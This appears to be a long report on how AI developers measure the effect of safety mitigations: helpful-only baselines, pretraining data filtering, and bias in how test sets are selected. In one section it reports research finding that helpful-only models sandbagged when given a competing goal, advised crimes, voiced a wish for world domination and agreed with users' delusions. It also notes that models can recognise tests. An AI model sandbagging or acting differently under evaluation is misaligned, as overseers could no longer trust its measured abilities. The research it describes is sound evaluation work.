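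### How system cards in 2026 describe their baselines

The terminology has since improved. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defines its "helpful-only" snapshots as versions from which it removed safeguards and other harmlessness training. It tested several of these, several safety-trained snapshots and the release candidate. Its assessment of dangerous abilities took into account the scores from every snapshot, and many published results come from whichever snapshot did best.

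Using the highest score from several snapshots is a cautious way to decide whether a model might be dangerous, but it makes a poor baseline because the highest score is partly luck. If five equally able snapshots each had a 50% chance of answering any given question correctly on a 100-question test, the top one would score about 56% on average. Subtracting a single mitigated score from that figure would overstate the mitigation's effect by about six points. The top snapshot may also change from one test to the next, so outside researchers may have no single model to request.

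By July, Anthropic was reporting the kind of paired result that Bowen and colleagues wanted, at least for one test. In the card for Claude Opus 5, the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign on its own, and the fully trained version refused to try. In September, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with its threshold for harmful manipulation. A refusal rate alone would not have revealed either helpful-only result. The company considers the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive because the test has become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated.

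The September card also uses "no safeguards" loosely. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 and in another as having "no safeguards". It uses nearly the same words for the helpful-only version, which is a different model. Mythos 5.1 has had safety training, and it refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. A researcher who treated it as an unmitigated baseline would miss the effect of that training.

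Refusals lowered some of the safety-trained snapshots' scores on the card's biology tests, so Anthropic took several results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but it ran a harder group of tests on the final model. The card reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks under the name Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.81 is so close to that threshold that it matters which snapshot produced it. The helpful-only snapshot also refused or underperformed on what Anthropic calls "a small fraction" of biology tasks. The company believes that this does not significantly affect its conclusions, which is plausible for a judgement about overall risk, but researchers rerunning the comparison would need to know the fraction.

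OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) usually compares the new model with the previous release, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the safeguards it adds in production, so these results reflect the models' own training. It left the protections for under-18s on when testing how the models treat teenagers. The card states both choices, and both are reasonable.

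Two other details make the gap between Sol and Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not refer to the same system in two different cards. OpenAI also generated the jailbreak prompts by instructing attacker models to beat earlier GPT models, and says that the older models' lower refusal rates are therefore to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data, which is a good check on whether Astra had merely learnt the attacks, but those prompts were also designed to beat the earlier models.

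The launch announcement for Astra is less careful. OpenAI reports that Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, and Astra in 0%. The announcement applies that qualification only to Sol. If Astra also ran without production safeguards, the difference comes from the model, but if it ran with them, they may account for some of the difference.

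### What else changes in a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model would be an ideal baseline if it differed from the standard model only in how often it refused. In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and in MATS, a similar programme for AI safety research, tested whether that is the only difference. They examined helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen series. One was Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and the other was an "abliterated" Qwen3.5 model. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal and removes it from the weights.

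Some of these models still refused harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 refused often, and Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. Other models in the group had changed in unintended ways. When asked eight open-ended questions that researchers use to detect broad misalignment, Jinx advised users to commit crimes and expressed a wish for world domination. Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions.

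The result most relevant to capability testing concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal in the system prompt, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the standard Opus 4.5. The standard model often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version reasoned that the assigned goal mattered more than accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their standard counterparts, or less. Ordinary capability tests give a model no reason to fail, but if a test includes a competing goal, a helpful-only baseline may look less capable than it is.

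The clearest figures came from questions about topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The researchers counted an answer as censored if the model refused or took the party's line.

| Model, with reasoning switched on | Censored answers | Of which took the party's line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, standard | 93.5% | 72.5 points |
| Qwen3.5, abliterated | 96.5% | 96.5 points |
| Jinx-32B | 55.0% | 50.0 points |
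| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0 points |

Abliteration removed the refusals, which had made up 21 points of the standard model's total, but the model then gave slanted answers instead. By its refusal rate it is an unmitigated model. For anyone who wants to know what the model would say without its training on these topics, it is no use at all. (The Claude figures have wide margins of error.)

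Because the researchers did not know how most of these models had been trained, they also made their own by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, mixing in mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models showed many of the same faults, including some misalignment, agreement with delusions, and regret when the user asked about a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data did not produce egregious misalignment, so the training to comply was probably responsible. OpenAI had seen a related effect in 2025 when it rewarded o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. The model became misaligned more broadly, and the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version.

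Other side effects can distort tests of particular mitigations. Most existing helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A developer that tested a safety prompt on such a model would conclude that the prompt hardly works. Many helpful-only models also ignored a user's mention of a bereavement or a break-up and just answered the question, whereas standard models nearly always expressed sympathy. In a test like OpenAI's on conversations with people in distress, a helpful-only baseline could do badly because training to comply had made it less sympathetic, and the developer would attribute the whole gap to safety training.

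Further training can partly fix these faults. The researchers wrote a constitution for a well-behaved helpful-only model, then trained models on questions about it and, in some versions, also on synthetic documents based on it. This reduced misalignment and regret and made the models better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. The models still agreed with delusions, and the versions trained on synthetic documents sandbagged more than the standard models did. Two helpful-only versions of the same model can therefore give different baselines, depending on how they were trained.

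Base models can refuse harmful requests even if nobody has trained them to, so starting from one does not solve the problem either. The researchers taught several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, and some of them then often refused harmful requests, presumably because of what they had learned from pretraining text. Other models may never refuse because someone trained them not to. Whether a baseline counts as "unmitigated" therefore depends on both its history and its behaviour, and a developer needs to describe both.

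### What to report about a baseline

A useful description of a comparison model has four parts, and most of it would fit in a short paragraph of a system card.

1. Its origin. This means the exact snapshot, the point in training it comes from, whether the developer left out the training to refuse or trained against it, and which filters and system prompt were active. If different tests used different snapshots, each score needs its own label.
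2. Its refusal rate on the test set itself, with the number of prompts. A rate from another set is a weak substitute, since a model may answer every question about phishing and refuse a tenth of those about viruses. Slanted or deliberately poor answers need a separate count, because a refusal detector will probably miss them.
3. Its scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, next to those of the mitigated system. Bowen and colleagues expect an unmitigated model to be at least as able as the mitigated one wherever refusals play no part, as roughly held for the Llama 3 models they fine-tuned. If the baseline scores much lower, some of its "safe" answers are probably failures of ability.
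4. Its known side effects, especially any that bear on what the test measures. Anthropic gives an example in the Mythos 5.1 card, where it warns that overconfidence and other weaknesses in scientific reasoning may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that its red teamers used.

The developer can report all of this without releasing the model. The refusal rate and the harmless scores contain no information about how to build a weapon. The training recipe is more sensitive, but a developer can say whether it trained against refusals without publishing the training data.

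## Working without the developer's unmitigated model

A developer can describe its baseline in full without giving outsiders access to it. An outsider who tests the invented chat model through the API can send the 200 phishing prompts and count about 12 unsafe answers, but can't check the developer's count of 60 for the unmitigated model. A few evaluators get access to the real baseline under contract. Everyone else needs a substitute: harmless questions that the mitigated system will answer, an open model with its refusals removed, a pair of small models trained with and without the mitigation, or the developer's previous release. None of these can confirm the count of 60, though some can show whether a figure of that size is plausible.

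### Harmless questions as a test of ability

Bowen and colleagues had no access to unmitigated models when they tested four commercial models from 2024. They estimated each model's underlying ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The models almost never refused these questions, so their safety training hardly affected the scores.

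To measure refusals, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what a malicious user might type. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

| Model | Correct answers, multiple choice | Compliance with 39 dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
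| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger mitigations before any release, o1 might have been safe behind a restricted API, and the other two might have been safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four might have been fit to deploy. The advice therefore depends at least as much on the chosen limit as on the measurements. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety assessment.

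With only 39 requests, the test can't rank o1, Sonnet and Gemini. Each complied with 10–15% of the requests, which is four to six, so the models differ by only one or two answers. For a model that complied with five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%, so it might really comply with one such request in four. GPT-4o complied with about 20, for an interval of roughly 36% to 66%. It was clearly more compliant than the others on these prompts, which all concern chemistry.

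Bowen and colleagues treat the multiple-choice score as a lower bound on what the unmitigated model can do. If the mitigated model answers correctly, it has the ability, and removing the refusals should not take that away. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because better prompts or tools might raise the score. Gemini's 45% is therefore weak evidence that its weights are safe to publish.

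Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The chemistry questions may not share this flaw, but if they do, a model could score 45% while knowing very little chemistry. So the lower bound applies to the test score, and only loosely to knowledge of chemical weapons.

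Even a perfect ability test would not show how often the model complied with harmful requests before its safety training, which is half of the comparison. In the phishing example, harmless writing tasks could show only that the model can write a persuasive email.

The method also needs filters that let harmless questions through, and the filters on some newer systems block them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, almost all biology queries were blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, from Understanding AI, reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anyone who ran WMDP's biology questions on Fable 5 just after launch would have measured mostly the weaker model. In August, Anthropic reduced these switches by about 85%, but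 requests about virology and toxicology still go to Claude Opus 5, and many of WMDP's biology questions are about viruses. Researchers who use this method now need to record which model answered each question and score each model's answers separately.

### Open models without their refusals

If a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can make the missing baseline themselves. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned each of five of Meta's Llama 3 models on a small private dataset. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning. AdvBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and the 39 chemistry requests come from the commercial test.

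| Model | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, 39 chemistry requests | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, 39 chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98% → 1% | 74% → 8% | 22% → 23% | 15% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% → 2% | 84% → 3% | 28% → 29% | 18% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% → 0% | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% → 6% | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% → 5% | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% | 15% → 23% |

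Refusals fell steeply, and the modified Llama models' multiple-choice accuracy stayed within two points of the released models'. This gives some support to the harmless-question method, but the team started from the released models, so any ability that Meta's safety training had destroyed would be missing from both versions.

The last column is harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B refused far fewer of the chemistry requests after fine-tuning but gave no more correct answers. Bowen and colleagues put little trust in this measure because the grader's results were inconsistent. It scored the original 3B model as refusing 84% of the requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. The rise in correct answers for Llama 3.3 70B, from 15% to 23%, amounts to three questions. Reporting only refusals would lead a researcher to conclude that Meta's safety training prevented a great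 deal of harm, when counting correct answers would show almost no effect.

For a cleaner comparison, both versions should come from the same starting point. In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the first on public instruction data as published, and the second on a version they had edited to discourage refusals. The second, helpful-only model's refusal rate was 71.59% lower than the first model's, with no loss of general ability. It was also 30.28% lower than that of the strongest rival method, which did reduce general ability.

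Ko and colleagues also propose testing such models on general ability (six standard benchmarks), refusals (four sets of prompts that are harmful or only look harmful), and the ability to judge harmful answers fairly under whatever policy the user sets. To test this judgment, they built a set of 196 pairs of answers in which the more helpful answer is also the harmful one. Their model's accuracy on these pairs was 29.25% higher than the best alternative's. Any baseline should pass the ability and refusal tests. The pairs matter mainly to people who want to use a helpful-only model as a grader or, as Ko and colleagues do, to produce feedback for training other models.

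The twin that refuses, however, picked up whatever policy was implicit in the public data, much of which consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and had no deliberate safety training. The 71.59% therefore measures the effect of refusals learned from that data, and a company's own safety training could have a larger or different effect.

Researchers can use a helpful-only version of Llama as a baseline for checking claims about Llama, although training a model to comply can have side effects. It offers only indirect evidence about hosted models such as GPT or Claude. It makes it plausible that they keep most of their abilities even when they refuse to use them, but it can't show how much their results would differ without mitigations.

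Open weights don't help outside researchers recover the unmitigated model when the mitigation is data filtering. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Training gpt-oss not to refuse doesn't restore the filtered content. If a matching model trained on unfiltered data exists, it isn't public.

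### Repeating the intervention on a small pair of models

Researchers can pretrain their own pair of small models that differ only in whether the training data was filtered. Few do, because it is expensive. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford such work and that the companies with the money disclose little about their pretraining. Two studies from August 2025 used this approach, one by EleutherAI with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and one by Anthropic.

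| | *Deep Ignorance* | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" |
| Material filtered out | Biology related to weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| WMDP score, unfiltered | 43.0% | 33.7% |
| WMDP score, filtered | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| Share of the above-chance score removed | 42% | 33% |
| Models | Public | Not published |
| Training data | Public, except the removed documents | Not published |
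| Filter | Code public | Classifier not published |

The scores come from different subsets of WMDP, so the 42% and the 33% are not a ranking of the filters.

*Deep Ignorance* trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Its strong filter rejected any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The 43.0% and 35.4% scores come from the 868 multiple-choice questions left after the team dropped those that other models could guess without seeing the question. In a harder format, where the model rates each possible answer separately, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is about chance. The average on general benchmarks fell by only half a point.

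The effects of the filtering also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had. But the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could restore access to much of the removed information.

The *Deep Ignorance* team released 18 models: the unfiltered baseline, five filtered versions, four earlier checkpoints and eight versions with additional interventions. An outsider can download both the filtered and unfiltered models and rerun the comparison, which isn't possible for any of the company claims described so far. The team could release the models because the filtered knowledge is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It still withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

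A researcher can still pick the wrong model. The paper's "Weak Filter" model had strong filtering in the main stage of pretraining and weak filtering only in the final stage. Another released model, with "e2e-weak-filter" in its name, had weak filtering throughout. The two differ by about one point on each of the dangerous-knowledge tests, so a researcher who confused them might never notice.

The baseline and Weak Filter models also differ outside biology. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the baseline scored 47.1% and the Weak Filter model 54.1%. Removing text about dangerous viruses is unlikely to have caused a seven-point improvement. The cause may be the documents that replaced that text, or chance variation between the two training runs, and either could affect the biology scores as well.

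*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is harder to check. It reports a 33% reduction in harmful capability, based on a drop in score from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 points. The 33% counts only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing. This is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The team also chose the filter and its threshold after comparing results on the same test, which probably inflates the figure slightly.

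In the study, the classifier that did best on synthetic documents was a large model given written instructions. When the team added it as a second step in filtering real pretraining data, the filtered model's score on dangerous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. An outsider who rebuilt the filter from its description could therefore get a different result even with an equally good published accuracy, and without the original classifier they couldn't tell whether the claim or their copy was wrong.

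Both studies used WMDP to develop and test their filters. The keyword list for *Deep Ignorance* came from a collection of papers that includes sources for the test questions, and Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents generated from WMDP questions. The results are good evidence that filtering can remove the knowledge WMDP tests, but weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge the benchmark doesn't cover.

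### Whether small-model results carry over

The models in these studies are almost certainly far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and *Deep Ignorance* left the effect of size to future work. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They estimated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about a thirtieth of the compute when the filter removed whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when it removed individual tokens. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

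If the trend continues, small-model studies understate the effect of filtering on a large model. But the trend compares filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size. The filtered models also got better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly, so a large filtered model may still do better on it than a small unfiltered one. The largest model in the study is smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so applying the trend to large models requires a long extrapolation.

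The trend may not extend to other kinds of model or mitigation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the findings hold for biological models, which learn from sequences instead of prose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this may be because precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on them. After safety training, some models trained on data without toxic text were easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

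A small pair of models can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a developer's claim about data filtering. But it can't confirm the developer's number, which depends on the developer's own filter, data and model.

### The previous release as a moving baseline

The previous release is often the only substitute from the same developer as the mitigated system. Comparing the two can only show what changed between releases, as with OpenAI's October update. The previous release is also unreliable because a developer can change or remove a hosted model while keeping its name.

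Claude Fable 5 went through several versions of its safeguards in two months.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5. Filters block almost all biology questions, and a hidden safeguard weakens answers to requests about developing leading AI models |
| 10 June | After complaints, Anthropic announces that the hidden safeguard will become a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8 |
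| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces a narrower biology filter |

The June shutdown followed a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, it cut off everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Simula published its analysis of the system card during that time, when outsiders couldn't run even the tests normally open to them.

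Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak that led to the order in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on coding tasks on 11 June and again on 2 July could have found more refusals the second time and attributed them to chance or a change in the model itself, rather than to the classifier. Anyone who uses Fable 5 as the baseline for its successor, Fable 5.1, needs to give the test date as well as the model's name.

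The hidden safeguard was worse for reruns than the visible filters, because researchers could mistake a weakened answer for a sign of a weak model. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, after the change, users would see every switch to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Researchers can then separate the affected answers if they save this information with the text. The model that takes over can also change, and by August, Fable 5's blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5.

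Governments can also limit access to a baseline from the start. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to restrict the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI later used a model from that series, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the main comparison model in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

Retirement is more predictable than a shutdown, but outsiders usually lose access to the model permanently. For example, OpenAI scheduled the GPT-5 chat model for removal from its API in July 2026. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic, or an evaluator it gives access, could therefore rerun an old comparison years later, but the commitment doesn't give other researchers access to the retired models.

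An outsider's best protection is to run both releases close together in time, while both are available, and to save every answer with its date and the model's name. Other researchers can then regrade the answers after the older model is no longer available, though they can't try new prompts on it.

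## Obtaining the test data and knowing how it was selected

An outsider who has two systems to compare, whether the developer's own or substitutes, still needs the test set. In the invented phishing test, this is the original 200 prompts, since a test with new ones would be a replication. The outsider also needs to know how the developer chose the prompts, because a poor selection can make one of two equally safe models look safer.

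### What to ask for

| Entry | What the developer would supply | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Every prompt or conversation, or a fixed random sample, each with an identifier | Nobody can compare answers item by item |
| Source | Whether users, staff, contractors or a model wrote each item | The model may recognise artificial items as a test and behave differently |
| Selection rule | The size of the original pool, the reason for keeping each item, and any model whose answers influenced the choice | The set may favour one of the two systems |
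| Languages | The number of items in each | A rerun in English misses failures in other languages |
| Conversation length | The number of turns, and whether the tested model writes every reply or only the last | Failures late in a conversation go missing |
| Harm categories | A label for each item and a total for each category | A different mix changes the average |
| Version and date | A version number and a record of changes | Two scores under one name may come from different sets |
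| Exclusions | What the developer dropped, why, and whether it had already seen the results | Dropping awkward items can improve a score |
| Overlap with training data | Whether either system trained on the items or close copies of them | A good score may reflect memory |

The source of the test data matters because models are good at recognizing tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

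Developers tend to fill in these entries only partly. The self-harm and mental health tests discussed earlier belong to a family that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes them as multilingual and "highly multiturn", but gives no counts by language or length. OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which also warns that scores from outside its own table are generally not comparable, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time. A researcher who requests the Production Benchmarks therefore needs to give a date to identify the version.

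Overlap between the test and the training data is hard for outside researchers to correct. They can try to detect leaked items and drop them, but *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) reports that scores stayed substantially inflated when much of the test had leaked, even with a detector that missed only about 14% of the leaked items and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. It also notes that the remaining items may no longer represent the original test. A statement from the developer about what it trained on would be more useful than trying to detect and drop leaked items.

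### Selection on failure

OpenAI built its automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This was sensible because its recent models were close to perfect on the older standard test, which could no longer show whether a new model was better. But choosing cases this way gives the next model an advantage, whether the existing model handles that kind of conversation badly or usually handles it well and gave one bad answer by chance.

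Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations with people in distress. The old model has a 0.1 probability of failing each of 9,000 of them and a 0.8 probability of failing each of the other 1,000, which it handles less well. The developer runs every conversation once and gets about 900 failures from the larger group and 800 from the smaller one, an overall failure rate of 17%. It keeps only those 1,700 conversations as its new test set.

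If the developer reruns the unchanged old model on the 1,700, it fails about 90 of the 900 and 640 of the 800, for a total of 730, or 43%. A new model also fails 17% of the original 10,000, but its failures are unrelated to the old model's. The 1,700 are therefore an ordinary sample for the new model, and it fails about 289 of them, or 17%. The developer reports a fall from 43% to 17%, a 60% reduction in failures, although the two models are equally safe.

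More generally, if *p* is the old model's probability of failing a given conversation, its expected failure rate on the selected set is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. Here that is 0.073 / 0.17, or about 0.43. The expected rate on the selected set is higher than the model's true average unless the model is equally likely to fail each conversation.

The size of the distortion depends on how the new model differs from the old one.

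| New model | Failures, all 10,000 | Failures, selected 1,700 | Real reduction | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spots as the old model | 17% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the weak spots in common | 17% | 29% | 0% | 34% |
| Unrelated weak spots | 17% | 17% | 0% | 60% |
| Old weak spots repaired, nothing else changed | 10% | 10% | 41% | 77% |

In the last row the improvement is real, but the selected set makes it look almost twice as large as it is. A stricter selection rule makes the problem worse. If the developer kept only the conversations that the old model failed twice in a row, the old model would fail 71% of them on a third run, and an equally safe model whose failures were unrelated to the old model's would appear to cut failures by 76%.

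*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a related effect in leaderboards, where models can rank higher through luck as well as ability, even if each is tested only once on a fresh test.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed a similar effect with real models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four tests of language understanding and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filters generally lowered all models' scores. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But models built from the same pretrained model as the filter did disproportionately badly, and the ranking of the others depended on which model had done the filtering. These models were small by today's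 standards and the tests didn't measure safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

The filtered sets also contained an unusually large share of items that human annotators disagreed on. A safety test could have the same fault. If the grader wrongly marks a good answer as a failure, the conversation enters the set, and the developer then compares its models on the cases that are hardest to grade.

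### Whether this affected OpenAI's result

The invented example shows only that selecting conversations on which models failed can produce a large apparent improvement. To estimate how much of OpenAI's improvement came from this selection, an outsider would need to know which "existing models" OpenAI used to choose the conversations, and how often the October model fails on the same conversations as the August version.

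OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for the October launch, and these show by far the largest gains of the 13 categories in the addendum. The other 11 tests already existed when the August version came out, and their gains were much smaller. Selecting the new conversations from the August version's failures would produce this pattern, but so would effective training, since OpenAI set out to improve these subjects. The 65% reduction that OpenAI estimated from production traffic suggests that a good part of the mental health gain is real.

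OpenAI avoided the crudest form of the error by running the August version on the finished tests instead of counting every selected conversation as a failure. In the invented example, a developer that skipped this step would report a fall in the failure rate from 100% to 17%.

### How to find out

The selection rule may show whether the test data favours one system. If the developer chose items by subject, or collected the failures of both systems in the same way, neither system has an obvious advantage. If it used only the baseline's failures, the reported reduction is probably too large. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, is unusually open about its selection. It names the models that helped to filter its questions and compares the scores of models from those families with the scores of three models that played no part in the filtering.

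A developer can also publish both systems' results on the whole pool, before selection. In the example, these would be 17% for each system. If the developer doesn't publish them, someone can draw a fresh sample from the same source and run both systems on it. The sample can be limited to conversations about suicide or delusions, as long as nobody uses either model's answers to decide which ones to keep.

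Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this remedy on the company's own models. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write another. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

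That striking gap comes from few cases. The comparison covers at most nine categories for each release, and for GPT-5.4 only four of the nine changed by that much. The random sample also had failures. It underestimated one of GPT-5.4's faults by a factor of 21, and across all 20 categories it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Still, a developer that relies only on prompts its earlier models failed risks misjudging the direction of a change as well as its size.

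By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting results for GPT-5.6 Sol on both selected and randomly sampled data. From the random sample, it predicted that disallowed responses on mental health would fall from about 0.03% of replies with GPT-5.5 to about 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Results like this help outsiders interpret those from selected data, but only OpenAI can rerun this one because the conversations are private.

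Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 of these conversations, it picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Its estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is useful for common faults, but the sample is too small for rare ones. At rates like those for mental health, 100,000 conversations would contain about 30 failures from one model and 20 from the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

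Selected tests are still useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the random-sample method at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and some of the most serious harms are rarer than that. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that hard items can also separate two models that score about the same on easy ones. A developer can keep its hard test and remove most of the bias by choosing items without considering where either of the compared systems failed.

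### Forms of partial release

Developers often keep test data private to protect users or to stop later models from training on it. They can still release part of it, and what outsiders can do depends on which part they release.

| What the developer releases | Can an outsider rerun the test? | Can an outsider replicate it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few hand-picked examples | No | Loosely, by writing similar items |
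| A fixed random sample | Yes, on the sample | Yes |
| A public half, with a hidden half | Yes, on the public half | Yes |
| A generator that makes new items | Only with the original items as well | Yes |
| Nothing, but a third party runs the hidden set | No, but the third party can | Only with items from elsewhere |
| Everything | Yes, while the models are available | Yes |

A fairly small random sample can be enough. If OpenAI released 200 of its mental health conversations, chosen at random, the margin of error on each model's failure rate would be about six percentage points or less, which is easily enough precision to check a fall from 73% to 8%. The few exchanges that OpenAI printed in its blog post show the style of answer it wants, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

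A developer who publishes half of the test items and hides the rest needs to split them at random and report a separate score for each half. Outsiders can then rerun the public half, and a much better score there than on the hidden half would suggest that the model had learnt the public items. The split does not correct for selection on failure, because if the developer chose items that a model had failed before splitting them, both halves have the same bias.

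With a generator, outsiders can produce as many new test items as they need. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes "Dynamic Mental Health Benchmarks with Adversarial User Simulations", a name that suggests a test in which a simulated user talks to the model. Such conversations develop differently on every run, so an outsider with the simulator could replicate the result but not the exact conversations. Some generators also adapt to the system they are attacking. In a pilot study for the benchmark organisation MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on others. If a developer tunes such a generator against its old model and then uses the prompts on both the old and new models, the comparison again relies on items selected because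 the old model failed on them.

### AILuminate: a hidden set run by a third party

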